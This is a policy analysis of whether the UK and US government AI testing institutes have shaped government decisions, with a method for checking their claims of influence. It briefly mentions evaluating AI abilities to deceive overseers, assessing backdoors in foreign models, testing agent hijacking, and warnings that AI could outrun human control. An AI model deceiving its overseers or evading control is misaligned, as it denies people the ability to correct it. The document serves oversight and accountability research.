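# Did the UK and US AI institutes shape government decisions? Their claims checked against the public record

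## The two institutes and their place in government

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British office is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. Both began in November 2023 under the name "AI Safety Institute". They work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are known largely for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it.

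Both institutes advise policymakers but do not make policy themselves. Their leaders and ministers say this advice informs government decisions about AI. Laws, orders, strategies and consultation records can show at least part of how far it does. Interpreting those records requires knowing what each institute is allowed to do, whom it serves, who funds it, and who writes the documents in which decisions appear.

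### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced UK AISI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a command paper, which is a document that a minister formally presents to Parliament. The paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The government had announced the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in April 2023 and funded it with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed elsewhere in DSIT as policy work. The people who tested models and the people who wrote AI policy therefore worked in the same department but in different teams from the start.

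The paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It listed four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; effects on society; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving the people in charge of a system.

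Ministers also limited the institute's role in the 2023 paper. The institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it is not responsible for decisions to release a model. According to the paper's glossary, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment, so a developer can release a model that does badly in the institute's tests. The institute's access to models depended on a voluntary pledge by the leading companies. The paper gave the institute no basis in law, though ministers have promised one.

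In that founding paper, ministers already claimed that the institute's research "will inform UK and international policymaking". This was a forecast, made on the day the institute was created.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

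Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The 2023 paper only partly supports this, because its section on societal effects lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things that early evaluations would probably cover. The institute may never have put much effort into bias, but Kyle's "always" is still stronger than the founding document supports, which is a reason to check ministers' accounts of the institute against earlier texts.

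The AI Security Institute now says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risk, and it lists policymakers in the UK and allied governments as the people it informs. It has close ties to the top of government. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and vice-chair, Jade Leung, are both former AI advisers to the prime minister.

A November 2026 letter shows the access this brings. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He cited their letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read out its conclusion that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though the directors called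 themselves "highly uncertain".

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. He also offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. Few research bodies of this size brief a head of government directly. A briefing gives a decision-maker evidence, but it doesn't show whether they would have decided differently without it.

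### The US institute and its three names

The American institute has changed its name twice, and the second change can confuse people searching for its documents. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki entry, Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million.

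In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the US institute as CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name and giving it a list of tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current list. The center is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It develops guidelines with the rest of NIST and helps industry write voluntary standards. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

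The center has two further tasks that bear on influence inside government. It coordinates evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office, and it represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Still, the center presents itself mainly as a partner for companies, whereas UK AISI presents itself mainly as an adviser to governments. A fair check has to allow for this difference, because CAISI has done part of its job if a company fixes a weakness after its tests, even if no government decision follows.

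CAISI, like its British counterpart, has no power to license or block a model. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that no law obliges federal officials or AI companies to listen to the center. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has legal powers and used them in 2026 to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, but those powers belong to other officials in the department. When the article appeared, Congress had not written the center's responsibilities into statute, so another commerce secretary could change the form that an earlier one gave it.

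The third name came in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies now have to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page first published in 2024 and updated in November 2026 because of the order, lists the order's number as 14434.

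NIST last modified its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, one day after the order was signed. The center now appears on NIST's site as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Judging by the timing and the vocabulary, the order very likely caused the renaming. The center's task list uses "SI systems" for what are usually called AI systems. NIST's news list uses CAISSI for the newest items and CAISI for those of the preceding year, so a search for either name alone will miss documents. Most of the work discussed here appeared under the name CAISI.

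### Money and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much larger than its US counterpart. It says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants.

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer reported that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but gave no headcounts. The funding ratio is consistent with UK AISI's £66 million, which is roughly $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's budget, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet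 Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million in October 2026).

The gap is likely to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury presented this as a single sum, not a yearly one, so it should not be added to the £66 million. It is still more than ten times CAISI's funding for a year. Proposals before Congress in the summer of 2026 were smaller. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed, and would write its existing role into law. A draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million.

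An office's size affects how many models it can examine and how many officials it can brief. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Size may also explain this difference. Talent probably doesn't, since the same article ranks CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

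### Where governments record their decisions

An institute's work can influence a government decision only through the people who make that decision, and those people write different kinds of documents in the UK and the US.

In Britain, acts of Parliament carry the most weight. Ministers decide what most bills should contain, government lawyers draft them, and the two Houses amend and pass them. Departments write strategies and command papers, which state what the government intends to do. Before many decisions, a department runs a consultation. It publishes proposals and questions, then a response that summarises the replies and announces its decision. A minister can report a decision to Parliament in a short written statement, as Kyle did with the renaming. The Treasury writes the Budget and the accompanying announcements, which settle who gets money. Departments and specialist bodies such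 as the National Cyber Security Centre publish guidance for organisations on good practice, usually without the force of law.

In the United States, members of Congress and their staff write statutes, including the yearly appropriations acts that fund agencies. White House staff draft the executive orders with which the president directs federal agencies, such as Order 14434 and the 2026 order on frontier models. White House offices also write strategies such as America's AI Action Plan of 2025, in which Trump assigned CAISI work with American developers. Agencies issue binding rules under powers Congress has given them. They also publish guidance, often in draft first. NIST, for example, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI document about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from an AI system's help. The General Services Administration, which buys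 on behalf of other agencies, writes most of the purchasing rules and contract terms, and it has an agreement with CAISI on evaluating AI before purchase.

What these texts show about influence depends partly on who wrote them. DSIT writes much of Britain's AI policy and also contains UK AISI, so its policy teams can use the institute's findings without citing them. When a DSIT document praises the institute, the department is praising its own work. CAISI is further from the center of power, as part of an agency within a department, while the White House writes many of the most important texts. A guideline that CAISI publishes is its own output, and it becomes evidence of influence once another body adopts it or relies on it.

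### The incentive to report influence

A research office that can't grant licences or collect fines, as a regulator can, has to justify its budget in some other way, most obviously by showing that people in power use its work. UK AISI faced this pressure from the start. In the 2023 command paper, the UK government promised to continue the Taskforce's level of funding for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money. That is an ordinary condition on public spending, and an institute could meet it by showing that the risks are growing, though showing that ministers rely on its advice would also help.

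CAISI depends more visibly on political favour. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on testing agreements with three companies. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, though NIST's news list has since included items on Chinese models. Staff therefore have good reason to present their work as useful to the president's aims. They also have reason to keep quiet about advice their superiors ignored or influence that would embarrass them.

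Ministers also have a stake in the institutes' success, because they chose to fund them. In its 2025 press release on the renaming, the UK government said the country was ready to enjoy the benefits of AI "thanks to the work of the Institute". It didn't name a decision the Institute had shaped, so the claim can't be checked against the public record.

The reports may still be true despite this incentive. An office that had changed a policy would have the same reasons to say so as one that had not, so the motive doesn't show whether a claim is true. Staff who attended the meetings may also know things that outsiders cannot see. But the incentive does affect which events are reported. Annual reviews and speeches include successes and mostly leave out briefings that changed nobody's mind, so every item on a list of achievements may be accurate while the list as a whole gives too favourable a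 picture.

Outside observers provide useful evidence, though they have interests too. Transformer judged that UK AISI "appears to have more influence across government" than CAISI, in an article that argues for strengthening CAISI. The extra £120 million is also ambiguous evidence. It could mean that ministers value what the institute tells them, but it came after months of rising alarm over security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which Hürriyet Daily News described as putting pressure on governments to act. A worried government might have paid for more testing whatever it thought of the institute's earlier advice.

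## What the institutes say they have achieved

In their reviews, progress reports and budget requests, the two institutes mainly list models tested, tools published, researchers hired and agreements signed. An institute can do all of this well without any minister or agency acting on the results, so most of the reported achievements are not claims about government decisions. The claims that do concern government decisions need to be separated from the rest before anyone compares them with laws and strategies.

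### Five types of claim

The simplest claims are about what the institutes did. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then director of UK AISI, reported that it had "tested more than 30 of the world’s most advanced models". Test records, published results or mentions of the tests in a developer's safety documents would support this.

A product claim is about something other people can obtain. For example, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), "We have open-sourced Inspect, our platform for running AI safety evaluations". Anyone can check this claim by downloading the software.

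In December 2025 the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, a public overview of two years of testing. According to the government's factsheet of 18 December, the report "will be used to inform policy decisions". This statement of intent is a prediction, so nobody could confirm or refute it that day. Checking it requires a later document in which a government makes or announces a decision, and some idea of when such a document should have appeared.

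A claim that a government has used an institute's work goes further, because it concerns something that has already happened. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that Inspect "is used by other governments and some of the leading AI developers". The best evidence for such a claim comes from the government itself, as a citation, a finding that reappears in the text of a decision, or an official's account. Officials who run Inspect are using the institute's software, but that doesn't show that any test result affected a decision.

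Claims to have caused a decision are the hardest to support. Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, made one when he wrote that its early work "led to 2 important outcomes". Supporting a claim like this takes all the evidence needed to show that the work was used, evidence that the work came before the decision, and some sign that the government would otherwise have decided differently, such as an earlier draft.

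Only statements of intention, use or cause count as claims of influence. Many statements about companies fit none of these categories, because the companies made the decisions themselves. Those statements are coded below as activity.

### The British reports, 2023 to 2026

The earliest reports came from the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth measured its progress mainly by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The department had 3 years in June 2023 and more than 50 in September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first report. The total reached 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. These totals measure how well the government was recruiting, but not what ministers did with the advice.

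The September report makes one claim of influence, about an individual. Hogarth wrote that Nitarshan Rajkumar, an AI researcher recruited by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had "materially influenced" Britain's efforts to invest in AI safety.

The second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 30 October, is more specific. The Taskforce wrote that it had supported DSIT and the University of Bristol "to help launch major investments in compute", chiefly Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. Funding Isambard-AI was a specific decision, so spending records could show when ministers made it and perhaps who advised them. But "help" could mean anything from writing the technical case to attending a few meetings.

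The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), makes the strongest causal claim in any of these documents. Hogarth described the Taskforce's demonstrations at the start of the Bletchley summit, Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, and a discussion paper on AI risk that the government had published shortly before. He wrote that these efforts led nine leading companies to agree to work with governments on testing their next models, and led Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Donelan to turn the Taskforce into a longer-term institute.

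Demonstrations at the summit can't have caused the decision to found the institute, because Sunak announced it in a speech on 26 October 2023 and the summit opened on 1 November. The Taskforce's earlier work may still have persuaded him, or he may have seen the demonstrations while they were being prepared, but Hogarth gave no evidence of either.

In its May 2024 progress report, the institute listed as its "products" its safety tests, Inspect, and an international scientific report on AI safety for which it provided the secretariat. It described its core work as building the capacity to assess risks "so that policymakers are informed". It also noted that Britain had not yet introduced new AI legislation, so it could not claim to have shaped any.

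Six months later, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported evaluations of 16 models. They wrote that these gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". That could be true even if no government ever intervened. They also welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, but didn't suggest that the institute's findings had prompted it.

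The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came with two official descriptions of its purpose. The factsheet promised that it would inform policy, while a UK government press release of the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described it as "not intended to make policy recommendations". These are compatible, since evidence can inform a decision without recommending one, but the report's influence is harder to trace without recommendations to compare with later decisions. For example, the report found that AI systems' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, which could support several policies or none. The report itself stated a more modest goal, to "promote a shared understanding" of what AI can do.

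The UK AI Security Institute continued to report tests and partnerships in spring 2026, announcing a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a collaboration with Microsoft on testing and research.

### The 2025 review, item by item

Beaumont's review lists ten achievements, so it can be coded in full. In the table below, each entry's main type is what most of the entry describes, and the last column records anything the entry adds about governments.

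| No. | Achievement | Main type | What Beaumont added about governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published the Frontier AI Trends Report | Product | Policymakers get a clear view of AI progress; no use named |
| 2 | Tested more than 30 models | Activity | Nothing |
| 3 | Developed better evaluation methods | Product | Nothing |
| 4 | Found vulnerabilities and helped developers fix them | Activity | Nothing |
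| 5 | Expanded its open evaluation tools | Product | Use: governments run the tools; none named |
| 6 | Invested in outside research | Activity | Nothing |
| 7 | Ran exercises and briefings across government | Activity | Intention: teams can plan and coordinate better; no decision named |
| 8 | Advanced international collaboration | Activity | Cause: the institute "helped launch" an international network |
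| 9 | Expanded its work with AI developers | Activity | Government agreements with three companies include work with the institute |
| 10 | Strengthened its own strategy, culture and leadership | Activity | Nothing |

None of the ten entries names a British law, strategy or rule that the institute's findings shaped. Seven are mainly about activity and three about products, though another reader might call the evaluation methods in the third entry an activity.

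The seventh entry is the only one about preparing the British government, and it names no decision, department or plan. Beaumont wrote that the exercises "ensure that the UK is not caught off guard", a strong claim for which he gave no evidence that a reader could check. He also quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on the need to think now about future threats. The quotation supports the case for holding such exercises but isn't evidence that they worked. Any decisions that followed may be in closed records.

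Three other entries concern governments. The fifth is a claim about the use of software rather than findings. The ninth refers to the UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. The texts of the agreements would settle whether they include those commitments, but they would show that the government gave the institute a role, not that its research influenced the terms.

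The eighth entry is Beaumont's December 2025 statement that the UK institute had helped launch the network, an intergovernmental body, "two years ago". That date looks wrong, because in May 2024 the institute still described such a network as something it wanted to build, and the members first met in November 2024. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* says the network "was founded by" CAISI, then called US AISI, in November 2024. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco. Both institutes may have contributed, and Beaumont's word "helped" is consistent with that, but neither account mentions the other institute's part in the launch.

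### The American statements

A comparable American document is the set of slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026. Six of the slides cover CAISI's work. Four of these are mainly about activity: evaluations of American and foreign models, agreements with outside partners, a taskforce of federal agencies, and work on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI's request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions. The other two slides are mainly about products, one covering tools for testing whether attackers can hijack an agent and the other covering draft guidelines for AI evaluators.

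The closest thing to a claim of influence concerns the taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). CAISI chairs it, and its members include the departments responsible for homeland security, energy and defence, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of its goals is to "distribute findings to key partners" in national security for use in their own work. This describes the likely users more clearly than Beaumont's seventh entry does, but it is a statement of intent and, like that entry, doesn't mention any decision.

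Five of the six slides quote a task from America's AI Action Plan beside related CAISI work. NIST's news item *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* also begins with Trump giving the center its task. American statements therefore mostly present the institute as carrying out policy, while British ones credit their institute with guiding it. Quoting the plan shows that the White House wanted the work done, but not that CAISI helped write the plan. The work also does not always closely match the task. For example, the plan calls for guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI, but the goal on CAISI's slide is to develop guidelines for frontier developers.

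Part of the contrast probably comes from the audience. Beaumont was writing for the public, and NIST's staff were briefing advisers on how they were carrying out the president's plan.

Budget requests might seem the natural place to claim influence, but NIST's requests measure output instead:

- NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI, including the new US AISI. The measure of success was the number of benchmarks (standard tests) that staff evaluated on new equipment, rising from 3 in 2025 to 12 in 2029.
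- The passage on AI research in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) names neither US AISI nor CAISI, and claims no effect on any decision.
- NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* sought $27 million for CAISI. Its only performance measure is the number of published reports on frontier models: 8 in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, against 4 or 5 a year without the increase.

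The number of published reports can rise even if no officials read them. It also depends on permission to publish, which the administration withheld for at least part of 2026.

NIST does make stronger claims when it can. In the 2024 submission, it wrote that its existing cybersecurity work "was used in creating the strategy and implementation plan", referring to the White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Readers can check that claim because it includes a document, a date and a kind of use. US AISI was only a few months old at the time, so NIST could hardly have made a similar claim for it. But NIST made no such claim for CAISI in its 2027 funding request either, when the center had existed for more than two years, including its time as US AISI.

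Speeches and interviews by the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, need similar care. Audioboom's *Elizabeth Kelly, director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, on AI policy* (2024), the notes to a podcast interview, describes her as a co-author of President Biden's executive order on AI, which she was then carrying out at the institute. Her influence on the order is therefore not evidence of the institute's influence. According to Reuters' *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (2024), she also acknowledged the limits of the science, telling a conference that December that developers themselves were struggling to prevent abuse of their systems, which left governments without an easy fix to adopt.

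According to NIST's news list, CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI when it is buying systems for USAi, the government's AI platform for federal agencies. Outsiders could follow up on this claim.

### How the wording works

The most common verb in these claims is "inform", which can describe very different events. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists "state awareness" as one of its three routes to impact, meaning that staff share findings with decision-makers, who can then target interventions better. On that account, the institute has done its part once officials know the facts, whether they then reject a finding or rewrite a policy because of it. The factsheet's phrase "will be used to inform" is even vaguer, because it doesn't say who will use the report.

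Similarly, according to the factsheet, the institute's findings "feed into day‑to‑day engagement" with AI companies, security partners and other countries. That describes sharing information rather than making decisions, so even proof that this engagement took place wouldn't show that the findings influenced policy.

"Secured" is a much stronger word. Ilott and Leung wrote that at the Seoul summit in May 2024 "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies", taking credit for the result. Whether the institute deserves that credit depends partly on who "we" refers to.

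In these accounts, "we" often means the whole British government. Ilott and Leung wrote that "we signed an agreement with the US AISI" in April 2024, but according to the institute's progress report the following month, the signatories were Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They also wrote that "we" launched the international review of AI safety science. In Hogarth's earlier account, the Bletchley summit agreed to the review and the institute supplied the secretariat. Civil servants commonly use "we" this way, so it may not be meant to mislead. But it can make a decision by ministers look like an achievement of the researchers, so checking these claims requires establishing which of them acted.

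### Claims specific enough to check

Ten of the institutes' statements name an agreement, project, tool or recipient precisely enough to check. Some concern company commitments, which count here because governments sought them.

| Date | Claim | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | The Taskforce helped launch investment in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Cause | Frontier AI Taskforce |
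| 5 February 2024 | The Taskforce's demonstrations and the government's risk paper led nine companies to agree to testing with governments | Cause | Hogarth |
| 5 February 2024 | The same efforts led ministers to found the UK institute | Cause | Hogarth |
| November 2024 | The UK institute secured commitments from 16 companies in Seoul | Cause | Ilott and Leung |
| November 2024; repeated December 2025 | Other governments use Inspect | Use | Ilott and Leung; Beaumont |
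| December 2025 | The UK institute helped launch the international network | Cause | Beaumont |
| Undated | The US institute founded the same network in November 2024 | Cause | NIST |
| 18 December 2025 | The Trends Report will inform policy decisions | Intention | UK government factsheet |
| By March 2026 | CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration will support evaluation of AI in federal purchasing | Intention | NIST |
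| 27 March 2026 | TRAINS will pass test findings to national security agencies for use in their work | Intention | NIST |

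## How to test a claim of influence

Even an institute's most specific claims of influence cannot be checked just by searching for its name in a law or strategy. The institute may have influenced a decision without the text showing it, and a decision that matches its findings may have had other causes. Political scientists and evaluators of public programmes have long faced this problem, and a workable check can borrow methods from both.

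### What political scientists say about taking credit

David Mayhew gave the standard account of credit-claiming in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He argued that members of Congress try to make people believe they are "personally responsible for causing the government" to do something those people want. Voters who believe this have a reason to re-elect the member. But Congress has 535 members, Mayhew noted, so few voters will credit one of them with a major law. Members therefore prefer to claim small, local benefits, such as a grant to a town, which one person could plausibly have arranged.

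*The Impression of Influence* (2014), by Justin Grimmer, Sean Westwood and Solomon Messing, examines how legislators claim credit for government spending, using a large collection of congressional texts and experiments on how constituents respond. It finds that legislators announce projects long before work begins and imply that they deserve credit for spending they had little part in securing. Constituents respond more to the reported action than to the amount of money, so legislators lose little by claiming credit broadly.

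The comparison is useful even though an AI institute doesn't stand for election, and the ministers and Treasury officials who fund it know more about government than most voters do. Mayhew's limit suggests particular care with claims about large outcomes that many people worked on, such as an international agreement. The later study suggests care with early announcements and vague words like "helped".

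### Process tracing

Political scientists often use process tracing to work out what caused a single event. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defined it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. He recommended starting with a timeline, then asking what one would expect to see at each point if each explanation were true.

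The tests themselves come from Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, a chapter of a methods guide for students. Van Evera graded predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain to the extent that the explanation must be wrong if the prediction fails. It is unique to the extent that no other known explanation predicts the same thing. Combining the two gives four kinds of test:

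- A hoop test is certain but not unique. If the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but being there doesn't make him guilty. For an institute, the obvious hoop is whether its work existed before the decision.
- A smoking-gun test is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun just after a shooting is almost surely guilty, while one seen without it may be guilty too. The equivalent would be a dated draft in which officials change a provision and give the institute's test result as their reason.
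- A doubly decisive test is both, like a bank camera that records the robbers' faces. Van Evera called such tests rare.
- A straw-in-the-wind test is neither, and can only nudge an opinion. A minister's praise for the institute belongs here.

Collier warned against applying these categories rigidly, because the same clue can change category with the checker's assumptions. In his example, from a Sherlock Holmes story, a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If it is extraordinarily odd for a trainer to carry such a knife, it proves that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is only somewhat odd, the knife merely suggests this. Similarly, a citation of an institute is a straw in the wind if the department cites its own institute out of courtesy, but it comes close to a smoking gun if the department cites only what it relied on.

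Missing evidence needs the same care. Van Evera described a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Sceptics point out that the leaders' diaries, letters and archives never mention a plot. Believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. They disagree about how likely a real plot was to appear in the archives. Similarly, anyone who finds no trace of an institute in a government strategy must first judge how likely real influence was to leave one.

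### Contribution analysis

Process tracing can lead a checker to look for a single cause, but an advisory body is usually one of several influences. John Mayne, an evaluation specialist, designed contribution analysis for that situation. His 2008 ILAC brief, *Contribution Analysis*, was for managers of programmes that could not be tested with an experiment. Managers can use the method to judge whether a programme contributed to a result, without having to show that it was the only cause.

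Mayne set four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result, which On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010) quotes in full. The programme must rest on a theory of change, a reasoned account of how its activities should lead to the result, and at least some of the key players must accept that account. The programme must have carried out the activities. The expected chain of results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have examined other influences and either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged their contribution.

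For an AI institute, the chain might be that staff test a model, the results reach the officials responsible for a policy, the officials accept them, and the policy changes. Most of the institutes' published evidence concerns the first link. Mayne's approach reveals how thin the evidence is for the later links, because a checker has to examine each link, look for the weakest, and seek more evidence there. Its weakness is that a plausible story the participants agree on can meet much of the standard, and here the participants are often the people claiming credit.

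### The procedure

The checker first rewrites the claim so that a record could prove it wrong, naming the piece of work, the decision and the difference the work made. "Our testing informs policy" might become "the department had the institute's cyber results before it wrote its strategy, and the strategy relies on them". If the original names no decision, it can't be rewritten this way, and no document could count against it. A checker can also turn a modest claim into a bold one and end up refuting something nobody said. Keeping the original wording beside the new version makes this mistake easy to spot.

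Next, the checker finds the decision text, the document in which the government makes or announces the decision. Governments often issue a press release alongside it, which is easier to find and tends to include more credits. If the institute appears only in the release, the mention is publicity rather than evidence of influence. Officials also revise texts after publication, so a list or number that doesn't match the original claim may come from a later version.

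The institute's work must also have come before the decision. Comparing the date officials received the results with the date of the policy's earliest draft is a better check than comparing publication dates. Officials can see results months before the public does, and ministers can settle a matter long before they announce it. If a consultation paper contained the final policy before the tests took place, the tests didn't produce it.

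After establishing the order of events, the checker searches the text for the institute under all its names and separates citations of its findings from mentions that only give it a task. A citation is weak evidence of use if it sits in a background paragraph and the decision would read the same without it. A distinctive definition, threshold or figure carried over from the institute's work can reveal use even where the text cites nobody. The usual mistake is to overlook an earlier source that both documents drew on, which becomes clear when the same phrase appears in an older document by someone else.

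The papers published around a decision often provide better evidence of influence than the decision itself. Comparing a consultation response with the original proposal shows what changed and which replies the department credits, though the department writes its own summary of those replies. If the policy is the same as proposed, the consultation didn't change it. UK AISI has less reason than an outside body to reply to a consultation run by its own department, so its absence from the replies is weak evidence that it had no influence. An impact assessment, the official estimate of a policy's costs and benefits, usually sets out the options officials considered. Evidence to parliamentary committees is useful because members can press vague witnesses.

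The next step is to consider rival explanations, meaning other causes that could have produced the same decision. Van Evera pointed out that monthly sales of mittens and snow blowers rise together because winter drives both. Similarly, an alarming new AI model can lead an institute to publish a warning and a minister to act, without the warning influencing the minister. A good list of rivals includes at least one that is hard to dismiss and allows for more than one explanation to be true. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorsed later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can operate together.

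The checker also needs an account from someone with no stake in the answer, which is rare. An auditor or a historian with access to the files would be ideal. A company official who admits that an unwelcome test changed a policy is also persuasive, because the admission is against the company's interest. The most common error is to count repeated reports as independent sources. Several news reports that use the same verb and the same figure probably come from one press release.

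Finally, the checker gives one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | What the checker has found |
|---|---|
| Not testable | The claim names no decision, or no record could prove it wrong |
| No trace found | There is a decision text, but nothing connects it with the institute's work |
| Named | The text mentions the institute or gives it a role, without drawing on its findings |
| Used | The text cites the institute's findings or carries them over |
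| Changed the decision | Independent evidence shows that the decision would otherwise have gone differently |
| Contradicted | The record conflicts with the claim |

The verdict depends on the evidence, not on how important the decision was. A law that gives an institute new powers is a major event, but it is rated only "named" if its text doesn't draw on the institute's findings. "No trace found" means only that the search found no evidence of influence. The institute may still have had some, though this is less likely if its influence would probably have left a trace.

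### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that dependence exact. In its odds form:

odds of influence after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there was influence ÷ probability of the evidence if there was none)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Van Evera's two properties correspond to its numerator and denominator. A prediction that is certain has a probability near 100% if there was influence, and one that is unique has a probability near zero if there was none.

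In an invented example, a checker starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that an institute influenced a strategy. The checker thinks the strategy would have an 80% chance of citing the institute if the institute influenced it, and a 30% chance even if it did not, because departments like to show that they have an expert body. A citation is therefore 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7, times as likely with influence as without it, so finding one raises the odds to 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%. The absence of a citation is 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29, times as likely with influence as without it, so finding none lowers the probability to about 22%.

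If the strategy concerns a secret field, where officials cite little, the two figures might be 30% and 10%. Finding no citation then gives a ratio of 70 ÷ 90, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

| Invented case, starting from 50% | Citation likely if influence | Citation likely if none | Probability after finding one | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
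| Secret field | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

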